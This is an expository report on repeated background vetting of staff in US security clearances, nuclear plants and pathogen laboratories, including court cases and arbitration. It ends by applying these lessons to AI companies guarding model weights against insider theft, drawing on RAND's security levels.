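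These searches are only loosely "continuous". The memorandum sets a minimum frequency for each one, but ODNI redacted the frequencies in the public copy. Rap Back, an FBI service, does work almost continuously. It notifies an agency when police submit an enrolled person's fingerprints after an arrest. After a pilot with selected companies, DCSA (2026) began extending it to the wider contractor workforce in February. Matching by fingerprint also avoids most confusion between people who share a name and date of birth.

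When a search produces an alert, staff check whether it concerns the right person, whether the agency already knew about the matter, and how serious it is. Agencies must act immediately on signs of an imminent and serious threat to the person, other people or a building. Many alerts need no further inquiry. For the rest, the agency asks an authorised investigator to collect documents or interview the person. The person often first hears of the problem at this stage.

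An adjudicator then applies the same guidelines used for the initial clearance. Under the 2020 memorandum, each alert has one of four statuses: open, closed without action, closed with a condition or waiver attached to the clearance, or closed with the clearance suspended or revoked.

Under federal rules, once the government tells a contractor that it has denied, revoked or suspended an employee's eligibility, the contractor must immediately cut off that person's access to classified information. Jones points out in *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* that the rule doesn't cover pay, reassignment or dismissal, and that the notice is usually of a suspension. A company with no unclassified work may let an employee go over an allegation that the government later drops.

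People with only temporary eligibility have even less protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, withdrawing temporary eligibility does not count as a denial or revocation, and they cannot appeal it.

Under continuous vetting, everyone with a clearance still has to report certain foreign contacts, travel and other events, and contractors' staff must submit a new questionnaire every five years. DCSA counts the five years from the date of the last questionnaire and applies the same period at every clearance level. Holders of Secret clearances used to complete the form every ten years, so they now complete it twice as often, even though they no longer have scheduled reinvestigations. DCSA also asks for a new questionnaire when it cannot confirm that another agency has enrolled the person in continuous vetting, because agencies do not yet recognise one another's enrolments.

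### What the searches have found

The clearest early evidence comes from an Army pilot described in the White House budget office's *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014). The Army ran automated record checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. For 731 of them, or 21.7%, the checks found unfavourable information that had arisen since the last investigation and nobody had reported. In 99 cases, about 3% of those checked, the information was serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke access. The problems included debt, domestic abuse and drug use.

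The pilot shows how much the old schedule missed, but the pilot had no comparison group. The budget office also did not report how many of the 99 people would have lost access anyway at their next reinvestigation, or whether any of them had misused classified information.

Enrolment then grew quickly. In October 2021 DOD News reported that DCSA had enrolled everyone in the Defense Department with a clearance, about 3.6 million people. The *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) lists complete enrolment of the national security workforce among the reform's achievements. In September 2026 a DCSA official said about 948,000 contractor staff were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*), which implies a total of about 3.8 million people.

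Progress outside national security has been slower. By mid-2026 agencies had enrolled 54% of people in "public trust" jobs, whose abuse could damage confidence in government without endangering national security. They had planned to finish in September 2025.

An earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, covering the second half of 2025, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter. "New" means that no one had already reported the matter. At that rate, 100 people would generate about 23 such alerts in five years. That is close to the share of people with unreported problems in the Army pilot, although one person can set off several alerts and the two programmes did not search the same records.

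The Council also cites a DCSA estimate that continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour three years earlier than the old system in high-risk jobs (including those with Top Secret access) and seven years earlier in moderate-risk jobs (including those with Secret access). The Council does not explain how DCSA made this estimate.

The figures are higher than the intervals alone would suggest. On the old schedule, perfect checks would have found a problem after an average of two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret. The rest of the gain may come from late reinvestigations, or from checks that missed the problem the first time. The estimate can cover only problems that leave a record the system can find, so it leaves out an employee who passes documents to a foreign officer undetected.

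Alissa Czyz, a director at Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told a House subcommittee that continuous vetting generated about 30,000 alerts for review per quarter in the 2023 financial year and more than 100,000 in the third quarter of the 2025 financial year (Czyz, 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). Agencies have enrolled more people and added more sources of data, so the rise does not mean that cleared staff are behaving worse.

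Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026, taking an average of 13 days for each. It classed 92% of them as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000, as high. The department's total is five times the government-wide figure, so the two almost certainly count different things. The department may be including raw database matches that DCSA would discard before review.

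Following up on alerts has begun to recreate the old bottleneck. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the number of pending alert cases that need an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. These cases and a surge in requests from the military and other agencies helped push DCSA's total stock of investigations from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000.

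The delays also affect contractors. LaToya Coleman of MANTECH, a defence contractor, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that open alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' security officers in resolving alerts. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information and had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

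Continuous vetting also failed conspicuously in the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. He began sharing classified documents in an online chat group in 2022, after the Defense Department announced that it had enrolled its entire cleared workforce. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. As with Snowden, the useful evidence was at his workplace. Air Force investigators later found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report everything they knew.

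### Unreliable figures and late software

GAO doubts many of the statistics the government uses to oversee this system. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared 305 statistics that ODNI held on seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 with the agencies' own case files. It found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, 63% in all. Of the inaccurate ones, 34 were wrong by 100% or more.

The seven agencies are not a random sample, but they are responsible for reporting on more than 90% of people with a clearance. The auditors could not tell whether a case file was itself wrong, so the true error rate may be higher.

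The statistics on continuous vetting were among the worst. GAO judged 86% of them inaccurate or incomplete, the same share as for processing times. The errors in processing times came mainly from one mistake by DCSA. For years, it left out too many slow cases when calculating averages, which made the system look faster than it was. GAO (2026) found that ODNI had still not addressed the reliability of its data.

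The government has not defined success for the programme in a way anyone could test, so better data would not settle whether it works. ODNI's goal for vetting is "to establish and maintain a trusted workforce", which GAO considers too broad to compare results against. ODNI officials told GAO that they use the data to judge progress only on timeliness. The 2020 memorandum made agencies report how many people they had enrolled, how many reinvestigations they had deferred or requested, and how many alerts were open and for how long. It did not add a requirement to count alerts by outcome.

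No public study has measured how much espionage, sabotage or violence continuous vetting has prevented. No one has published estimates of how many people it deters, how many insiders pass every search, or how many employees lose work over alerts that prove wrong. Agencies enrolled different groups at different times, so researchers could have compared incidents among similar staff before and after enrolment. But espionage is so rare that even a study of millions of people might find no clear difference. Theft, fraud and lesser security violations would be easier to study.

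National Background Investigation Services, the computer system behind the reform, is years late. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones, and Czyz puts the projected cost from 2025 to 2031 at a further $2.2 billion. GAO considers the cost estimate reliable. It considers the schedule unreliable because the programme has not identified which delays would hold up the whole project. The programme's managers answer that such an analysis would misrepresent the flexible way they develop software.

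In the meantime, agencies run continuous vetting on older systems. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed for a 2025 report said that delays to the new system had disrupted their continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council now expects to introduce the full version for national security staff in the 2028 financial year and to enrol the entire federal workforce by September 2028. In its mid-2026 report, the Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

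### What an alert means when insiders are rare

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if very few people are doing what it looks for. Suppose an employer checks 5,000 staff, of whom five are real insiders in the narrow sense of people who are betraying the employer. The check flags half of the insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

insiders flagged = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

others flagged = 0.02 × 4,995 ≈ 100

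The check therefore flags about 102 people, two or three of whom are insiders. A flagged person has roughly a 2.4% chance of being an insider, which is 24 times the chance for a randomly chosen member of staff, so the flag is informative. But an employer that dismissed everyone flagged would dismiss about 40 innocent people for each insider, and would still employ the two or three insiders the check missed.

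A follow-up investigation changes the numbers considerably. If it clears 95% of the innocent people and keeps 80% of the insiders under suspicion, about five innocent people and two insiders remain. This is why the American system separates the alert from the decision, and why a shortage of investigators does more harm than just causing delays.

Repeating a check wrongly flags more innocent staff. If the employer runs the same check every year and errors fall at random, the check will wrongly flag almost 10% of innocent staff, about 480 people, at least once in five years. It would also flag nearly all of the five insiders at least once, unless it misses the same ones every time.

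The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and several US security agencies use it to screen staff repeatedly. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed an accuracy it considered generous. Lowering the threshold for failing the test catches more spies but also fails more innocent people.

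| Check | People checked | Insiders or spies | Caught | Missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record check in the example above | 5,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.4% |
| Polygraph, low threshold | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the low threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy. With the high threshold, it has to investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies pass and may be trusted more than before. The Council concluded that polygraph testing was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees.

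One advantage of a record alert over a failed polygraph is that a correctly matched record of a drink-driving arrest or an unpaid debt is true whether or not the person is a spy. An innocent person who fails a polygraph may have done nothing at all. After a record alert, the employer can offer help with the debt or decide that the arrest does not matter. Most of the 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people probably concern problems like these. At that rate, 5,000 staff would produce about 56 alerts a quarter, few if any of them about espionage.

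### NASA v. Nelson

In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered what a government may ask people who have already worked for it for years, a question that alerts and questionnaires raise. The case came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA with its own employees. NASA had not required background checks when these employees were hired, and some had worked there for decades.

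In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a common identity standard for everyone with long-term access to federal buildings, and officials decided that contract staff needed the same basic check as civil servants. NASA added the requirement to its contract with Caltech, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in 2007. Employees who did not complete the check by that October would be barred from the laboratory and lose their jobs. Robert Nelson and 27 colleagues sued. None of them had a security clearance, and the government classed their jobs as low risk.

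They objected to parts of two forms. The employee's own questionnaire asked about illegal drug use in the previous year and, if there was any, about treatment or counselling. The government sent the other form to referees, former employers and landlords. It asked whether they had any reason to question the employee's honesty, and whether they knew of anything adverse about the employee's finances, alcohol or drug use, mental stability, general conduct or "other matters". A federal appeals court found that the question about treatment and the open-ended questions on the second form were likely to breach a constitutional right to informational privacy, which is a right to keep personal facts from the government.

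The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion treated the government as an employer managing its own workplace, with more freedom than it has when regulating citizens. The Court saw no reason to treat long-serving contract staff differently from civil servants, because they did much the same work. It considered the questions reasonable and typical of what private employers ask. It also reasoned that the question about treatment helped employees, since it let the government distinguish people who were addressing a drug problem from those who were not.

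The Court also rejected the employees' argument that the government must show that each question is necessary or the least intrusive way to get the information. It relied partly on the Privacy Act, which limits what personal records federal agencies may keep and generally forbids them to disclose those records without written consent.

Writing for the Court, Alito assumed, "without deciding", that the Constitution protects informational privacy, and held that the forms would be lawful even so. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but would have held that no such right exists. Because the majority left that question open, lower courts got no test for more intrusive programmes. The case concerned one questionnaire and one round of letters, and it does not settle how a court would judge years of automated searches through credit reports, travel records and social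 media.

The ruling also depended on the files staying confidential. Four years later, in 2015, intruders broke into the Office of Personnel Management's computer systems and compromised vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractor staff, according to Czyz. The theft led the government to start building the new system that is now behind schedule.

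## Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories in the United States

US law requires some civilian employers to vet their staff repeatedly. Nuclear power plant operators must do this for anyone who works at the plant without an escort, and laboratories that hold certain pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must do it for anyone with access to them. Many of these people have no security clearance, and their employers do much of the vetting that government agencies do for clearance holders.

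### Access to a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, set up access programmes by rule in 1991. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it issued orders to strengthen control over who enters a plant, according to the NRC's *Access Authorization*.

The current rule, section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), applies to everyone who may enter a plant's protected or vital areas without an escort. The protected area is the guarded zone around the reactor, and the vital areas contain the equipment most important for safety. The rule also applies to armed guards, the officials who decide on access, and anyone whose job allows them to affect safety or security electronically, even from another site.

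Initial screening checks identity, past employment, credit and references, and includes an FBI fingerprint search and a psychological test. Applicants must consent in writing. They may withdraw consent at any time, but doing so ends the application, and other plants can see the withdrawal.

The operator must then repeat some of the checks. It must repeat them more often for critical jobs, such as reactor operators, armed responders, people who search for weapons, managers who grant access and administrators of the networks that run plant systems. In June 2026 the NRC proposed to relax several intervals.

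| Check | Most staff, current rule | Critical jobs, current rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Every 5 years | Every 3 years | Every 5 years for everyone, or 10 if the plant joins a federal monitoring service |
| Credit history | Every 5 years | Every 3 years | No repeat |
| Psychological assessment | No scheduled repeat | Every 5 years | No change |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year | Every year, but only if the supervisor sees too little of the person to form a view |
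| List of people allowed into vital areas | Every 31 days | Every 31 days | Every 31 days, or 6 months if the plant joins a federal monitoring service |

If a check is overdue, the plant operator must withdraw the person's access until the check is complete. Clearance holders, by contrast, could keep their access while a reinvestigation was overdue. The plant's withdrawal is only administrative, and once it ends, the person generally does not have to declare it when applying to another plant.

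To catch problems between scheduled checks, the rule requires everyone in the programme to report behaviour by colleagues that could threaten safety or security. They take an examination on what to look for before they receive access, and a refresher course or another examination about every 12 months. Reports go to the manager who decides on access, called the reviewing official, who must reassess the person reported. If the official has reason to doubt that the person is trustworthy, the person loses access during the inquiry. A mistaken or malicious report can therefore keep an innocent worker off the site.

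Workers must also report their own arrests, charges and court appearances, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. The reviewing official must reconsider their access on the day the report arrives. If workers report honestly, this review happens within days of the incident instead of years later.

Someone who loses access has a right to know the grounds, supply further information and have an impartial manager review the decision. The operator cannot let the person back in during the review. Other plants cannot admit the person, even with an escort, until they repeat the full initial screening. A single adverse decision could end the career of a specialist in reactor operations.

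### What the regulator now thinks of its own checks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) contains one of the few official judgements on which repeated checks are worth making. It proposes to end repeat credit checks because experience since 2009 has shown that they "add little value", though the agency still considers a credit check important before first granting access. The agency thinks criminal records and observation by colleagues reveal problems more effectively.

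The agency doesn't say how many problems each check has revealed, so outsiders cannot test that view. It is also under a presidential order to reduce the burden on industry. It expects the whole package, most of which is unrelated to vetting, to save operators between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Still, a nuclear plant's operator normally learns from colleagues when someone is drinking heavily or in trouble, and a credit report may add little. The argument would be weaker for an employer whose staff rarely meet.

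The longer interval for criminal checks depends on services such as Rap Back, the FBI's arrest-notification system. The ten-year check would mainly find arrests that these services had missed.

The proposal had not become law by September 2026, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The NRC will also retire its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty and move their most important elements into broader inspections, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Total baseline security inspection would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. If the changes go ahead, plants will do less vetting and inspectors will spend less time checking it.

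### Random drug and alcohol tests

A separate rule, Part 26 of the same Title, requires drug and alcohol testing. Plants test people before granting access, at random afterwards, when someone's behaviour or condition suggests drug or alcohol use, after certain accidents, and as a follow-up when a person returns after a violation. Each year, plants must carry out at least half as many random tests as there are people in the programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to halve that rate for most plant employees but keep it for reactor operators, security staff and supervisors of critical work.

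A worker who passes a random test returns to the pool immediately, so nobody can count on a period without tests. Suppose a plant spreads its tests evenly over the year and selects each worker independently. At an annual testing rate of 50%, the chance that a given worker has no random test in a year is about e^(−0.5), or 61%. At 25%, it is about e^(−0.25), or 78%. Lowering the rate from 50% to 25% would raise the chance of going five years without a random test from about 8% to 29%.

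The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public list of annual results, *Performance Reports*, ends with 2015. The table below uses older figures, from a notice the commission issued in 1998, because they show how much the results depend on the reason for the test.

| Type of test, 1997 | Tests | Positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 84,320 | 1,096 | 1.30% |
| Random | 60,829 | 172 | 0.28% |
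| For cause | 722 | 149 | 20.64% |
| Follow-up | 3,296 | 31 | 0.94% |

Plants found about one positive result in every 354 random tests, and about one in every five tests for cause, which are given when someone has a reason to suspect a person. The 722 people tested for cause produced almost as many positive results as the more than 60,000 people tested at random. This supports the NRC's confidence in observation, at least for problems that colleagues can see or smell. Random tests also discourage drug use, but a count of positive results cannot measure that effect. These rates are not a guide to the present workforce, partly because the NRC added several opioids and MDMA to the standard test in 2022.

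The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) recent drug-testing data come from about 35 years of reports. Contractors test positive two to three times as often as plant employees. Detected attempts to cheat, usually with synthetic urine or another person's urine, make up 25% to 30% of drug-testing violations each year. Nobody knows how many attempts succeed. The NRC wants to let plants use saliva samples for every type of test, because a collector can watch the person give the sample.

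The rule punishes cheating on a test more severely than failing one. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive result and for at least five years after a second. A worker who tries to cheat is permanently banned after the first attempt.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The federal government regulates a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Scientists, technicians and students need approval from the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture to have access to one. Before either department decides, the FBI carries out a security risk assessment by searching criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases.

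The assessment mostly checks whether a person falls into a category that Congress has listed. These categories include people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people a court has committed to a mental institution. They also include most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. The FBI separately looks for suspected involvement in terrorism or work for a foreign power.

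Approval lasts at most three years under section 73.10 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the health department's version of the rule. The limit was five years until 2012. Renewal repeats the FBI's search, but no federal official interviews the person's colleagues or asks how the person is coping.

Tier 1 agents are those that could do the most harm, including the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Under section 73.11, a laboratory that holds one must itself assess people's suitability before they gain access and keep monitoring it for as long as they have access. Staff must report their own problems and those of their peers, and the laboratory must train them to do so. The regulation sets no interval for the continuing assessment and requires no particular test, so one university might interview everyone yearly while another relies on supervisors to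 notice problems.

Much of this system, including Tier 1 and the three-year limit, dates from the years after the FBI identified a government scientist as the source of the 2001 anthrax letters.

### Bruce Ivins

Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from.

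If the FBI was right about Ivins, he was the kind of insider a records check is least likely to find. He had no criminal record, and he needed anthrax for his job. He looked after the flask of spores that investigators later linked to the letters. He passed a polygraph in 2002, but FBI and Defense Department examiners who reviewed the charts years later concluded that he had used techniques to defeat it.

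Some people knew much more. In 2000 Ivins told a counsellor that he had mixed poison and taken it with him to watch a young woman play football. The counsellor later said she had contacted the police, who could do nothing because she could not fully identify the woman. Ivins had also emailed a colleague about his paranoia and broken into sorority houses, with which he had been obsessed for decades.

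A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, led by Gregory Saathoff of the University of Virginia, read Ivins's sealed psychiatric records with a federal court's permission. It reported in 2010 that his history should have disqualified him from a Secret clearance and that officials could have found the relevant information in his medical files if they had pursued it. On this view, the Army needed someone to follow up the checks it already made, not a new kind of check.

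The panel already knew whom to look for. Many scientists have had depression or taken psychiatric medicine without harming anyone, and an employer that removed them all would lose mostly honest staff, as in any search for rare offenders. Ivins's break-ins and talk of poison were more specific warnings, but he confided his thoughts about poison in treatment. If staff expect an employer to read what they tell a therapist, some will say less or avoid treatment.

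Two expert reviews in 2009, completed before the Saathoff panel reported, advised against relying on heavier screening. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, considered a national reliability programme for everyone with access to select agents, possibly including psychological tests and reviews of medical records. The board found little evidence that these measures predict who will become a threat, and it recommended that laboratory leaders strengthen the habit of watching for and reporting worrying behaviour.

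The National Research Council reached a similar view. It recommended keeping the FBI's assessment but letting people appeal on other grounds as well as factual errors, so that someone could explain the circumstances of an old conviction, for example. It did not think any screening tool could reliably exclude a future attacker.

The government took a middle course. A 2010 order by President Barack Obama led to Tier 1 and its suitability rules, which apply more demanding vetting to a smaller group. The rules emphasise reports from peers, as the reviewers advised. This might have helped with Ivins, whose colleagues had seen some of his odd behaviour, but only if they had recognised it as dangerous and the institute had been willing to act against a respected scientist.

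### What scientists say it costs

Many microbiologists argued that the controls would drive people out of the field and slow work that protects the public from these diseases. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested part of that claim in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2010 by analysing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. The numbers of papers and authors grew, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding. Authors also left at a higher rate than in research on a comparison bacterium outside the select agent rules.

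Vetting accounts for only part of that cost, because laboratories also had to pay for locks, inventories, inspections and training. Funding for biodefence also rose steeply after 2001, and laboratories that receive money quickly tend to spend it on buildings and equipment before they produce papers. Dias and colleagues show that research became more expensive under the new laws, but they cannot say how much of the increase came from background checks every three years.

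Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale pointed out in 2010 that some institutions had destroyed their collections of listed microbes rather than comply with the rules. This prevents insiders from stealing the microbes, but researchers may be unable to replace the lost strains.

Objections to intrusive vetting are about trust as much as privacy. The system depends on staff telling a supervisor when a colleague seems unwell or when they are unwell themselves. They are more likely to do so if the usual result is help and a temporary change of duties rather than a lost career. If they stay silent, the laboratory loses its best source of information.

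### When an employer must bargain over new checks

An employer with a unionised workforce may have to negotiate before it introduces recurring vetting. The National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers to bargain with their workers' union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) that an employer breaks this law if it changes such a condition without bargaining first.

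The National Labor Relations Board distinguished initial screening from later checks in two decisions issued on the same day in 1989. In *Johnson-Bateman*, a company began requiring drug and alcohol tests for employees who needed treatment for injuries at work. The Board held that the company should have bargained with the union first, because the tests could cost people their jobs and had little to do with the company's basic business decisions. In *Star Tribune*, the Board held that a newspaper did not have to bargain over drug tests for applicants, who were not yet employees.

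The same reasoning would normally apply to new credit checks, criminal record searches or questionnaires for current staff. If the employer and the union negotiate in good faith and reach a deadlock, the employer can usually go ahead without the union's agreement, unless an existing contract forbids the change.

A union may also have given up the right to bargain by signing a contract that lets management set security rules. In 2019 the Board began deciding this by asking whether the contract's wording covered the change. In 2024 it went back to requiring a clear and unmistakable waiver, which is harder for employers to prove.

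An employer does not have to bargain with a union over whether to run a check that a regulation requires. A nuclear plant must repeat the criminal history check for its network administrators within three years, even if the union objects. But section 73.56 allows the operator to check people in critical jobs more often, and a plant that chose to search yearly would probably have to bargain over the extra checks. It would probably also have to bargain over details the rule leaves open, such as whether staff are on paid time during a psychological interview.

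The duty applies only where employees have chosen a union. It does not cover supervisors and managers, who hold some of the most sensitive access.

### Exelon v. IBEW Local 15

Unions also negotiate over what happens after a failed check. Most US labour contracts let an employee take a dismissal to an arbitrator, a private individual chosen jointly by the employer and union, whose decision binds both. At a nuclear plant, an arbitrator's order to take someone back has little effect if the operator can still refuse that person entry. *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012), an article in the electrical workers' union magazine, *The Electrical Worker*, describes members in that position.

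*Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* (Posner, 2012) concerned two employees dismissed by Exelon, an operator of nuclear plants in Illinois. One had failed a drug and alcohol test and lied about his substance abuse, and the other had lied about his alcohol use. Exelon decided that the lies made both men untrustworthy and withdrew their unescorted access. When the union sought arbitration, Exelon asked a federal court to declare that NRC rules prevented an arbitrator from restoring access.

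The trial judge agreed with Exelon, but in March 2012 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reversed that ruling. It held that arbitrators may review a denial of access and order the operator to restore access if the denial was wrongful, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Labor — nuclear power plants — security clearance* (2012). Exelon had argued that the current rule ruled out review by an outsider because it requires an internal management review. The 1991 version clearly allowed arbitration, and the court did not believe that the NRC had later abandoned such an important policy without plainly saying so.

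In May 2012 the Seventh Circuit corrected a footnote in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* to add that workers can also go to court, citing a 1991 NRC statement that a person wrongly denied access could sue in state or federal court. People with government clearances have much weaker rights. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the civil service appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

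Richard Posner, a judge on the same court who was not on the panel, agreed that its decision was legally sound but found the result "disturbing". The NRC does not review individual access decisions, so either a company or a private arbitrator makes the final decision on who gets access to a reactor. Posner wanted a public body to hear appeals from both employers and workers, including workers at plants without a union, where the employer decides alone.

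Posner also worried that arbitrators tend to compromise. An arbitrator who always favours one side will get no more work from the other, so a common award is to reinstate the worker without back pay and with a final warning. That may suit a dispute over lateness, but it is a poor way to decide whether someone can be trusted near a reactor. Posner had limited evidence for this tendency. He cited studies and commentary on several kinds of arbitration, and acknowledged that one study of investment disputes found no such pattern.

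NRC staff also disagreed with the court's decision, and began work on a rule to settle whether outsiders could overturn access decisions. After nearly four years they recommended dropping it, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Staff Recommends Ending Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews* (2019). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2019) announced that August that it was ending the work. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019) reports that one commissioner, Jeff Baran, argued that the agency's rules had always allowed outside reviews. Because the rule was dropped, arbitrators can still overturn access decisions where a labour contract gives them that power.

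### How access to model weights differs

When a nuclear plant's operator withdraws someone's access, guards at the gate can keep that person away from the reactor, which removes most of the danger. A former employee may still know about the plant's defences but cannot remove the reactor. Stealing the fuel would require heavy equipment, and the missing fuel would be obvious.

Pathogens are closer to model weights than nuclear material is, because they can multiply. A scientist who removes a trace of anthrax from a flask can grow more, and the laboratory's inventory may still look correct. Copying model weights also leaves the original unchanged, and the thief can make further copies at almost no cost. Running a large model takes expensive computers, which a foreign state or a large company already has, much as making a weapon from stolen anthrax takes skill and equipment.

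Vetting therefore has to catch problems earlier for staff with access to model weights than for reactor operators. A nuclear plant that discovers in March that an operator became untrustworthy in January can still prevent sabotage in April, but an AI company that makes the same discovery may find that the weights were stolen in February. Limits on copying and a requirement that a second person approve large file exports protect the weights until someone notices the change in the employee.

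The nuclear rule offers a model for remote work. It covers people who can affect a plant electronically from elsewhere, and it puts network administrators on the same three-year cycle as armed guards. An AI company could likewise set its tiers by what a person's account can do, wherever the person works. It could also easily adapt the 31-day review of who needs to enter vital areas to review which accounts need to read model weights. That review requires no private information about anyone.

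Observation by colleagues would transfer less well to AI companies. Reactor operators work shifts together in a control room and can notice if a colleague arrives drunk or starts behaving strangely. Colleagues would notice less about an engineer who works from home and communicates mostly in writing. The NRC's case for dropping repeated credit checks rests partly on daily contact between colleagues, so an AI company with many remote staff should be cautious about dropping them too.

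An AI company also lacks the legal powers behind these programmes. Federal law lets nuclear operators send their workers' fingerprints to the FBI and requires plants to share adverse access decisions with one another. The psychological reassessment would be even harder to copy. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows an employer to require a medical examination of current staff only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A nuclear operator can cite a regulation that requires the assessment, but an AI company would have to prove the need itself.

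## AI companies: a proposed standard and current practice

Nuclear operators and pathogen laboratories repeat checks because regulations require it. AI companies have mostly received advice instead, from security researchers who have worked out in some detail how to vet people with access to model weights. The companies have published much less about whom they check and whether they repeat the checks.

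### RAND's five security levels

Much of the advice builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It describes five levels of security for companies that develop advanced AI. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats.

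| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that concern staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Regular training; drills to find employees who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider threat programme; a way for staff to report risks; tests that simulate an insider |
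| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | An advanced insider threat programme; occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access; personal protection for staff who handle sensitive material |

RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders and warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 up, the company must assume the attacker may already work there.

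The integrity tests at SL4 differ from re-screening. The employer usually stages a temptation, such as a stranger's offer of money for a file, and sees whether the employee reports it. This can reveal how someone behaves now, which a search of court and credit records cannot, but it requires deceiving honest staff, who may resent it.

At SL3, RAND relies heavily on reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company can avoid part of this dispute by letting researchers use a model through software that prevents them from copying it. The number matters for recurring vetting because an employer can interview 30 people every year much more easily than 3,000.

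RAND also describes how foreign intelligence services recruit employees. They may pay employees, threaten their relatives, or train someone for years before that person applies for the job. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state. For example, an employee who thinks AI research should slow down might hear from someone who claims to share that aim and asks for help.

A questionnaire that asks only about foreign contacts is less effective when recruiters use false identities. An employee recruited this way could honestly answer that they know no foreign officials. A better form would also ask about unusual offers, paid consulting and requests for information about work, whoever made them.

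RAND presents the levels as a way to judge how much protection a set of measures is likely to give, and does not say which level any company should reach. It considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### Research methods that people carry in their heads

The 2024 work covers only the theft of model weights. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better. These insights are much harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories.

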